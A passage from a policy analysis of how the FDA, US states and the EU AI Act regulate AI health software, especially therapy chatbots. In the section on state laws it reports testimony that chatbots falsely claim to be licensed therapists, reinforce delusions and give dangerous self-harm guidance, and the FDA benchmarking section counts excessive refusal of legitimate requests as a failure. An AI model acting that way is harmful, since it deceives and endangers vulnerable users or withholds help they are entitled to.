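| Drug-interaction warning, basis shown | Patient | Device | Device |
| Sepsis alert | Professional | Device | Device |
| Sepsis alert | Patient | Device | Device |

The legal result for the drug-interaction tool changes if the user changes or the basis is hidden, but not if a chat replaces the panel and does the same job. The panel always shows its link, however, while a generative model might leave the source out of an answer. The doctor could also ask whether the patient's fever is a sign of sepsis, and by answering, the chatbot would perform a device function that its maker may not have planned. Weissman and colleagues found that instructions to the chatbot may not prevent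 this.

Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared conversational software from UpDoc that follows up with patients between visits. Innolitics calls it a supervised language-model function but also describes it as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside." In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Both accounts could be right if the agency classified UpDoc's product by the fixed protocol behind its clinical decisions and ignored the language model that talks to patients. This is a guess at the agency's reasoning, but it would fit the rest of the scheme.

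### The August 2026 discussion paper

Open-ended chatbots are hard to fit into a system that regulates software by its intended functions. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. It followed two meetings of the agency's digital health advisory committee, including one on mental health chatbots.

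The discussion paper is not guidance, even in draft. The FDA states that the paper proposes no policy change, sets no expectations for marketing applications, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out its ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) observes that the paper also does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. A company therefore cannot use it to determine whether its health chatbot needs clearance.

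For functions that are devices, the FDA is considering a risk framework with two axes. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis, which covers what the function does. At the low end, a function gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart trouble. In the second position, it gives information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. In the third and fourth, the function itself takes action, for instance by prescribing a drug, first under a professional's supervision and then fully autonomously.

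The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software that only provides information can also rank high. Innolitics contrasts two of the paper's examples, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy and advising whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency room.

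In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the two axes to ISO 14971, the existing risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a function becomes more autonomous, people have fewer chances to catch an error before it reaches the patient, so harm becomes more probable.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should." Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A company therefore could not make its chatbot count as less directive just by rewording the answers. An SAE level, by contrast, is set by the maker's design intent and doesn't change with what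 the car does on the road.

A conversation can change a function's position on the first axis, even though neither axis measures whether a system talks. A patient might begin by asking what a blood pressure reading means and, ten messages later, be told to skip a dose. The FDA is therefore considering how to assess risk over realistic conversations. A panel with a fixed set of outputs cannot change in this way, so the interface matters here because it affects what the software can do.

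The agency is also considering whether functions for patients are riskier than the same functions for professionals, since patients may be less able to recognize a wrong answer. Similarly, it is considering whether a tool in a specialist's field is riskier when generalists use it.

Tools that advise people whether to seek care can cause harm by missing people who need it or by sending people who don't. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain consult a chatbot, of whom 50 are having heart attacks and the rest need no urgent care. If it sends everyone to the emergency room, it misses no heart attacks but causes 950 needless visits. If it sends only 100 people, including 45 of the 50, it causes only 55 needless visits but misses five heart attacks. The FDA wants to count both kinds of error, so a chatbot that always recommended the emergency room would not count as safe.

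### Testing software somewhat like a doctor

For open-ended chatbots, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment that borrows from the training and licensing of doctors. It reasons that nobody can test every input to such a chatbot, just as medical boards do not examine doctors on every case they might meet. The maker would test the finished product, as configured for its users, and not just the underlying language model.

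The assessment would begin with benchmarking, a large number of tests done away from patients. According to Innolitics, the paper proposes ten elements covering safety, clinical skill, reliability across different inputs and patients, and the conduct of AI agents. A maker would use those that suit its product's purpose and risk. A chatbot would have to recognize emergencies, admit uncertainty and stay within its scope. Refusing too many legitimate requests would also count as a failure.

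The maker would then confirm the results under clinical conditions. It could run the product on past patients' data, operate it in a live clinic with its outputs hidden from staff, have trained actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its performance on real cases. The most demanding option, a prospective study, would not be necessary for every device.

Several of the benchmarks concern conversation itself. They would test empathy, coercive language, the risk of automation bias, resistance to emotional manipulation, and whether performance holds up over long exchanges. Most of these tests would barely apply to a panel that displays a number. A panel and a chat could therefore have the same legal status as devices but need different evidence, so the interface would affect the maker's duties without determining whether the software counts as a device.

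The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. She also sees a more basic gap in the paper, which discusses how to test products against acceptance criteria but not how a maker should write the design requirements those criteria depend on, a task that is especially hard when outputs vary.

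### Responses to the paper

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supports the two-axis idea but opposes presuming that a tool is riskier because patients use it. It argues that a tool that collects information for a patient's next appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. This is a reasonable point about the size of the risk, and the activity axis already separates the two tools. The agency's worry that a user may be unable to tell when a recommendation is wrong still applies to the second tool.

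The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risks, much as a carmaker can choose Level 2 to avoid the duties of Level 3. It objects to the word "competency" because the regulator's vocabulary could make software seem more like a doctor than it is, and it prefers tests of specific tasks that do not imply "human-like or generalized competence."

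Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That argument is compatible with the decision-support exemption, despite some tension, because the exemption relies on professionals to check the software's recommendations. A doctor may be able to check one recommendation against a guideline without being able to measure how often the software is wrong.

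Some patient advocates want oversight that does not depend on intended use. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health. General commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview, even though people ask them medical questions.

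The FDA intends to use the feedback to develop guidance. According to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), that guidance was still planned as of November 3. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years, noting that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and key guidance years later.

### Loosening supervision in steps

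A regulator could start by closely supervising software at the upper end of the FDA's scale, where it prescribes drugs, and relax the supervision as evidence builds up. For example, a state could let an AI system issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments, which would limit the harm from a mistake.

In this example, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterward, when patients may already be using the treatment. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

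Such a schedule would isolate autonomy better than most comparisons between products, because the condition and the list of treatments stay the same while human supervision falls. In the FDA's terms, the system moves from supervised action toward fully autonomous action, and its required oversight changes without any change in how it communicates with patients. The state would also be making a version of the trade the FDA has asked about, by letting a product operate under observation and relying on what physicians find.

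The rarer the errors are, the more cases physicians must review to detect them. If they find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, and those cases are typical, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as about 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without one about one time in 20. After 500 cases without a serious error, the rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%, or six patients in 1,000. That may be tolerable for acne creams, but it would be much harder to accept for drugs that can do serious damage in a single dose.

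## Therapy apps and therapy chatbots

Panel and chat interfaces are harder to compare in software that treats depression, because in talk therapy the conversation is the treatment. A chatbot can put a drug-interaction warning into a sentence without changing the warning, but a maker that adds a chat window to a set of depression exercises may be adding a second treatment as well as a new interface.

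### Depression software with and without a chatbot

Rejoyn, a smartphone app from Otsuka and Click Therapeutics, has no chatbot. Over six weeks, patients with major depressive disorder do memory exercises with pictures of emotional faces and take lessons based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behavior. The FDA cleared Rejoyn as a prescription treatment, used alongside clinician-managed care, for adults aged 22 and over who already take an antidepressant. Medical Device Network reported that Rejoyn launched at an introductory price of $50, when no insurer had agreed to cover it.

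The evidence behind Rejoyn's clearance was modest. According to Innolitics, depression scores in an analysis of 354 patients fell by an average of 9.03 points with Rejoyn and 7.25 points, about four fifths as much, with a sham app. The difference of 1.78 points narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0568), though secondary measures improved significantly.

The FDA puts Rejoyn in a class of devices that provide a "computerized version of condition-specific behavioral therapy" (quoted in Innolitics' *MamaLift Plus*). These devices require a prescription and are used to supplement clinician-supervised treatment. The class definition does not mention how the software communicates with patients. In practice, according to Mondaq, the few mental health treatments that the FDA had authorized by late 2025 did not use AI. The FDA has since cleared another Click app, this time for schizophrenia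 and again as a supplement to a clinician's care (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*).

Woebot, a chatbot with scripted replies, launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017. It took people through CBT techniques in friendly conversations and needed no prescription. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* states that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot's products for adults, adolescents and maternal health. The company shut the app down on June 30, 2025. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Aguilar (2025) reports that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA requirements. She also argued that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it, according to STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025). Woebot had operated for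 eight years without clearance, so her complaint presumably concerned the more ambitious products the company wanted to sell.

One of those products, WB001, was for postpartum depression. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) notes that WB001 received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in 2021, which can speed up review but does not guarantee authorization. The FDA never authorized WB001, but it did clear MamaLift Plus, which treats mild to moderate postpartum depression with text, video and audio. Although the two products are fairly close to a matched pair, they are weak evidence that the FDA disfavors chatbots, because Darcy described an expensive process rather than a refusal.

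Companies make no medical claims for general-purpose chatbots, but many people use them for mental health support. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that nearly one fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. *A New Mental Health Rx?* (McKay, 2025) reports that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited people from using its products for advice that requires a professional license. A policy like this helps a company argue that therapy is not its product's intended use, even if the company knows that people use it that way.

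| Product | Interface | What the maker offers | FDA position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoyn | Exercises and lessons | Treatment for major depressive disorder | Cleared, by prescription |
| "Skill of the Day" app (an FDA example) | Daily exercise | Help keeping up coping skills for anxiety | Low risk, device rules not enforced |
| Woebot (closed in 2025) | Scripted chat | Nonprescription mental health support | No clearance |
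| General-purpose chatbots | Open-ended chat | No medical claim | Outside device review |

In these four cases, the FDA's treatment corresponds more closely to what the maker claims than to the interface. But the table includes no chatbot cleared to treat a mental illness, because the FDA has never authorized one.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence that such a chatbot could work comes from a trial of Therabot, a generative AI therapist built at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and coauthors, reports on 210 adults with major depressive disorder, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list. Among Therabot users, depressive symptoms fell by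 an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating-disorder concerns by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

Those percentages describe how much Therabot users changed, not how much more they improved than people on the waiting list. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it get no attention and know they are getting no treatment. People who used Rejoyn's sham app improved a lot, which suggests how much this can matter. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, has proposed comparing therapy chatbots with a chatbot that talks about something like the weather.

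The trial also did not test Therabot on its own. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the project, explained that staff monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The results also provide little evidence about general-purpose chatbots, because Therabot was trained on conversations that experts wrote by hand. Jacobson's team had first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but the replies were unsafe or ineffective.

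Later work has not settled whether therapy chatbots are effective. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues report on their randomized trial of a generative product at Woebot Health, but the trial was exploratory and focused on safety and user experience. GAO found that some companies reported completed or ongoing randomized trials of their chatbots, but experts still wanted more high-quality studies.

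### What the FDA's advisers would accept

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for major depressive disorder. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes it as a large language model that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. Adults aged 22 and over who were not in therapy would use it at home as a standalone treatment. The patient in the scenario has repeatedly refused to see a therapist but is willing to try software.

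The panel was more comfortable with this version than with any other, but it wanted clinicians involved at several points. A clinician would first evaluate the patient, partly to rule out causes such as substance use or a metabolic condition, and agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. During treatment, the prescriber would receive information about how the patient was using the device. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist on the panel, compared this to prescribing a drug and said he would feel responsible because "I'm the one who wrote the prescription." Members also discussed a one-tap button for reaching human help. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that the neurologist Ray Dorsey thought clinician oversight would almost certainly be necessary at first, before anyone considered letting patients use such products alone.

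The FDA then asked the panel about three nonprescription versions. The first would treat people who already had a diagnosis of major depressive disorder, the second would itself diagnose and treat the disorder, and the third would do so for several conditions related to sadness. The panel considered all three much riskier than the prescription chatbot, and the third riskiest. The panel would consider the first only for mild depression, with a reliable way to verify the diagnosis and evidence as strong as for supervised use. All the versions hold conversations, so the panel's growing concern came from the loss of professional supervision and the harder medical task.

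For patients aged 21 and under, the panel wanted continuous clinician oversight and large pediatric trials, even for a prescription product. Ami Bhatt, who chaired the meeting, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

Members worried that the chatbot's humanlike presentation would lead patients to treat it as a person and form unhealthy attachments to it, and they wanted its labeling to state clearly that it was not a human therapist. Thomas Maddox, another member, doubted that reminders would be enough to stop people from trusting the chatbot too much, and suggested that regulators might have to limit what such systems can do. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association pointed out that people ignore warnings they see often.

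### No authorization, but a pilot

According to GAO, the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026. But the FDA has allowed one into a pilot called TEMPO. According to FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the agency intends not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization, for selected devices in a Medicare program for chronic conditions. The companies must collect and report data on how their devices perform. The FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

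Limbic, a London company, is using the pilot to offer Unpacked, in which an AI voice agent gives 20-minute CBT sessions by phone to people with depression or anxiety. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews progress and session content, receives safety alerts in real time, and can take over. This resembles the supervision the advisory panel wanted. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* says Unpacked appears to be the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the United States under such a pilot.

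MedTech Dive reports that the FDA also selected SonderMind, which plans to offer a smartphone app for anxiety and depression to supplement therapy or medication. The app has thus received the same exemption from premarket authorization as Limbic's voice agent for the same conditions, so a conversational interface did not prevent the FDA from relaxing its rules. The two products differ in more than their interface, however, because SonderMind's app supplements other treatment while Limbic's agent delivers the therapy sessions.

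### State laws on AI therapy

States have regulated AI therapy more directly than the FDA has. Illinois was the first to ban the use of AI tools for therapy, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025), and it allows AI in mental health only for narrow purposes. Such a ban applies to the service itself, so a company cannot comply just by telling users that its therapist is a machine.

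A ban on posing as a professional restricts what a company or its chatbot can tell people. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count at least eight state laws devoted to bots designed for mental health care or presented as able to provide it. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first three, followed by Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. These laws restrict claims that an AI product is a mental health professional or can provide professional mental health care. Several states' companion chatbot laws contain similar restrictions, and Colorado's also covers claims to be another kind of licensed professional, such as a dietitian or an attorney.

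A disclosure duty is lighter, since it only requires a company to tell users they are dealing with AI. All 12 companion chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed impose one.

A chatbot that calls itself a licensed psychologist but offers only breathing exercises would violate a ban on posing as a professional, even if the exercises were harmless. If it dropped the title, disclosed that it was AI and began treating depression, it would satisfy a disclosure duty but could violate a ban on AI therapy.

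Connecticut's companion chatbot law, with some exceptions, bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of "offering mental health services." A company therefore cannot avoid the rule just by leaving therapy out of its marketing.

### Is talking the trigger?

The eight laws on mental health bots cover only software with a conversational interface, but not all such software. A clinic's chatbot that only books appointments falls outside them because it does not provide or promise therapy. If a maker turned Rejoyn's lessons into a scripted chat, the chat version could fall under one of these laws even though the original does not. Under the FDA's definition, both versions could be computerized behavioral therapy. The states' narrower focus makes sense if they are targeting software that takes over a therapist's side of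 the conversation.

States already require a license to offer conversation as professional treatment, but not to listen to a friend's problems. The AI therapy laws extend this approach to software, so they apply mainly when someone uses software to provide therapy or claims that it does so.

The bans on posing as a professional come closer to regulating humanlike presentation, but they target the false impression that a chatbot is a licensed professional. A warm voice and a first name do not amount to a claim to hold a license. In therapy, these features may help the treatment work. Limbic's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that a company study had found a stronger therapeutic alliance, the working bond between patient and therapist, when patients received the same protocols from a voice agent instead of as text. Jacobson argued at the FDA meeting that such a bond is to be expected,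 and that designers should direct it toward treatment instead of companionship. Banning every humanlike feature to prevent unhealthy attachment might also make the therapy less effective.

### Do the laws protect patients?

Supporters of strict rules argue that people seeking therapy may be vulnerable and may struggle to notice bad advice. William Agnew and Desmond Ong told the FDA's panel that language models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance on self-harm, and that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research warned that a user with a mild problem can quickly reach a crisis, and doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Some developers share these concerns. Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, reports that Joe Braidwood closed his therapy platform, Yara AI,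 after deciding that it was too dangerous. One difficulty was that the underlying technology did not track changes in a user well over time, so it was hard to tell whether the user needed more help than the chatbot could give.

The opposing argument is that these laws fall hardest on chatbots that specialists built for therapy. A company that designs a chatbot for therapy and says so comes under the therapy laws, while a general-purpose chatbot that makes no such claim may avoid them and remain available. Jacobson, who developed Therabot and so has a stake in the question, urged the FDA not to limit these tools to prescriptions or single diagnoses when so many people already use unregulated models. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports his estimate that the United States averages 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety per available provider.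 Many people who lose access to a therapy chatbot may therefore be unable to see a therapist instead.

Whether a ban reduces harm depends on how many people switch and how much worse the alternative is. Suppose 1,000 people use a therapy chatbot that gives dangerous replies to 1% of its users, or 10 people. If a state bans it and 300 of them move to a general chatbot that gives dangerous replies to 5% of its users, the number of people who receive dangerous replies rises to 15. If only 100 move, it falls to 5. A full comparison would also include the benefits that people lose when they find no replacement for the therapy chatbot.

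The available evidence doesn't show which outcome is more likely. Woebot closed while general chatbots stayed on the market, but Darcy blamed FDA requirements, not state therapy laws. Young people used chatbots heavily for mental health advice in 2025, when few states had such laws, so bans on therapy chatbots cannot explain most of that use. Because of this use, a state concerned about dangerous advice has to consider general-purpose chatbots too. Some states have begun to do so through companion chatbot laws. All 12 of these laws require companies to have protocols for detecting suicidal statements and referring users to crisis services.

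## The EU AI Act: high-risk status and the duty to disclose

Carmakers, device makers and therapy companies mostly answer to rules written for their own fields, but the EU's AI Act applies across fields. It has two separate tests, and a product can meet both, one or neither. The first is whether a system's purpose is on a list of sensitive uses or the system keeps certain regulated products safe. If so, the system is "high-risk" and subject to heavy duties. The second is whether a system interacts directly with people. If so, its maker has to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI.

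Under the Act, the provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is an organization that uses the system in its work. One company can be both.

Both tests apply only to AI systems. Article 3(1) defines these as machine-based systems that are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A system that only makes recommendations and one that acts alone are both AI systems, and neither becomes high-risk because of its level of autonomy. The definition does not mention conversation or humanlike presentation.

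### What makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. The first, through product safety law, covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Medical devices are among these products, so a chatbot that counts as one can become high-risk this way.

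*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Features that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

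Suppose an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein, has a voice assistant that explains the menus. The assistant is probably not a safety component. If the maker then lets nurses change the dose by speaking to it, a misheard number could injure a patient, and the assistant probably becomes a safety component. It sounds and behaves the same way in conversation as before, but the consequences of a mistake are much worse.

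The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. To qualify by this route, a system's use must be one of the specific uses listed under these areas. The European Commission treats the list as complete, and only a formal amendment can change it. The list includes judging a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. Tenant screening for private landlords has no entry of its own, but a screening model could be covered if it evaluates renters' creditworthiness.

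Stakes therefore matter mainly through the list of high-risk uses. Legislators decided in advance which uses could do serious harm, and regulators do not measure how dangerous each product is. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it omits harmful uses that nobody listed and covers fairly harmless products with a listed use unless they qualify for an exemption.

A system's autonomy has almost no effect on whether it counts as high-risk. In the Commission's reading, the "only relevant determinant" under Annex III is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and human involvement cannot change that purpose. A provider cannot avoid high-risk status by requiring a person to approve every result; the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. SafeRent's argument that landlords made the final decision would not help a provider here. The FDA is considering nearly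 the opposite approach for medical AI, in which a function ranks lower if a professional supervises it.

Since so much depends on purpose, a provider might try to keep its description vague. Under the general principles in the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose will include those uses, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

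Open-ended chat therefore has an indirect legal effect. A general chatbot can rank job applicants if someone pastes in their CVs, so on the Commission's reading, its provider must clearly rule out that use in all its materials or accept the high-risk duties. The maker of a dashboard that displays a factory's energy use has nothing to exclude, because the dashboard cannot rank applicants. The FDA currently leaves general-purpose chatbots outside device review when companies make no medical claims, so the European draft puts a heavier burden on companies that say nothing about regulated uses.

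Responsibility can also move to the customer. An employer that takes a chatbot with no high-risk purpose and sets it up to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

The Annex III entry on emotion recognition comes closer to depending on the interface. Emotion recognition is high-risk when it relies on biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioral traits. The European Commission counts inferences from facial expressions, posture or typing rhythm, and includes voice among the relevant traits. It does not count software that judges the tone of an article from its text. A companion app that infers sadness from users' voices could therefore be high-risk, while a version that infers it from their typed words might not be. The classification still depends on the data the app analyzes, so speaking aloud would not by itself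 bring an app under this entry.

### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system from high-risk status if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, checks past decisions for patterns or deviations, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make. The exemption exists because such a system usually does not materially influence the decision.

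The European Commission wants all four read narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for has a narrow procedural task, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful," or scores them, does not, because it has begun to evaluate them. A system that gives a benefits official the relevant law is doing preparatory work, but one that recommends how to decide a particular claim is not. Human involvement plays a small role, since it can help show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

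A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The Commission's hiring examples include two systems that look for inconsistencies in recruitment decisions. One audits past decisions using anonymized data and can be exempt. The other also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it remains high-risk even though it does not evaluate the applicants.

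A provider also cannot divide a ranking tool into small modules and claim that each does only procedural work. If the modules jointly influence decisions about individuals, the Commission would classify them as one system.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasons before the system goes on the market and register it in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, can review the classification and order the provider to comply. They can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk duties. Carmakers also choose SAE levels for themselves, but SAE has no comparable powers.

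### The main duties and their dates

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration among the duties for high-risk systems. Providers also need technical documentation and a quality management system. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

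When a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about people, Article 26 also requires the deployer to tell those people that they are subject to its use. This duty doesn't depend on whether the system is conversational, so it can apply to a scoring model as well as a chatbot.

The main high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, for systems in Annex III and a year later for those covered through product safety law. The European Union postponed these dates in the Omnibus to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

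The same regulation removed machinery from the products that the high-risk rules cover directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by August 2, 2028.

Companies also have to plan around draft guidelines that the Commission issued on May 19, 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to July 23, and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark, so a provider that departs from them should be ready to explain why.

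### Which systems have to disclose that they are AI

Article 50(1) was not postponed. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty also covers systems from before that date. In the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), which accompanied the official guidance on July 20, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen named chatbots and AI agents as examples of the systems concerned.

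The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide the test into four elements: there must be (1) an AI system that (2) its provider intends to interact (3) directly (4) with natural persons.

The first element excludes ordinary out-of-office emails and quick replies that follow fixed rules. A chatbot that follows fixed rules can therefore answer customers in full sentences and still fall outside Article 50(1). If Air Canada's chatbot was of this kind, Article 50(1) would not have entitled Moffatt to a notice.

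Interaction means a two-way exchange of information or actions "with a genuine conversational or responsive character." People might type, speak, show the system an image or touch it. The system can start the exchange, and a single prompt and reply is enough. A face-recognition gate does not interact because it only collects data. A spam filter does not either, even though users may give it feedback.

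An interaction is direct only if the exchange takes place between the person and the system. If a customer service employee drafts a reply with AI, reviews it and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee, and Article 50(1) requires no notice. A company is not exempt from the duty to disclose just because an employee could step in. If a service mixes human and AI replies, the provider must ensure disclosure for the AI replies that nobody has properly reviewed and sent.

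Natural persons are human beings, including professionals as well as consumers. The duty to disclose covers AI agents that deal with people while carrying out a task, but not two AI systems that exchange data in the background if their output is not meant to reach people.

The Commission gives many examples on each side, and some of them make near pairs.

| Covered by Article 50(1) | Not covered |
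|---|---|
| Customer support chatbot | Back-end decision support that only displays an output |
| Voice assistant | Automated transcription |
| Coding agent | Code auto-completion |
| Humanoid robot | Industrial robot in a closed setting |
| AI companion or robotic companion pet | Recommender system |

The Commission also excludes "single-turn route-planning tools," even though its definition allows one prompt and one reply to be an interaction, and a route planner takes one request and returns one answer. The Commission does not explain the difference, but the reason is probably the requirement of a conversational or responsive character.

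Suppose one traveler enters a starting point and a destination in a form and gets a route. Another asks a chatbot how to reach the airport by six without paying tolls and gets the same route in a sentence. Both tools do the same job with the same autonomy and stakes, but if this reading of the guidelines is right, the law is designed to require a notice only for the second traveler.

The duty to disclose covers the robotic pet, even though it might only turn its head and purr when somebody strokes it, because that is a response to a person. A system therefore does not need a conversational interface for the duty to apply. Having one is also not enough, because a chatbot built entirely on fixed rules is not an AI system.

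A separate exception covers systems that the law authorizes to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. An undercover AI agent would be useless if it had to reveal that it was AI. The exception does not cover a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public, so its users must still be told that it is AI.

### When the AI is obvious

A provider need not disclose the use of AI if it would be obvious in the circumstances to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect." The European Commission bases this standard on the average consumer in EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market, and then considers what an average member of that group would notice.

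Humanlike presentation directly affects the duty to disclose. The Commission tells providers to judge how obvious the AI is by considering writing and speech patterns, whether a voice sounds robotic or human, whether a chatbot's profile picture shows a person, and how personal the exchange can become. A robot's AI is more obvious if its mechanical parts are visible and less obvious if it closely resembles a living thing. Two assistants with the same model and the same job could therefore have different disclosure duties because one has a human voice and a photograph of a person.

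In practice the exception is narrow. The Commission limits it to cases where "almost no doubt" remains, and rejects the argument that everybody has already heard of chatbots. A provider also cannot rely on it if the system is open to the general public, including people to whom the AI is less obvious, such as children, older people or people with certain disabilities. Giving a shop's public chatbot a metallic voice is therefore unlikely to exempt it from the duty. The presentation factors mostly matter for products with an unusual setting or a restricted audience.

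Some consumer products do qualify. The Commission's examples include computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game, where the player knows nobody else is playing, and AI in a home appliance that only helps operate the appliance. A robotic pet that looks and behaves very much like a real animal does not qualify.

A system's intended users can also make it obvious that they are dealing with AI when the way the system interacts does not. The Commission exempts from the disclosure duty interactive systems that support diagnosis and suggest treatments, if they are intended only for properly trained health professionals, and coding assistants available only to professional developers. These users know what kind of tool they are using and have no reason to expect a human to respond.

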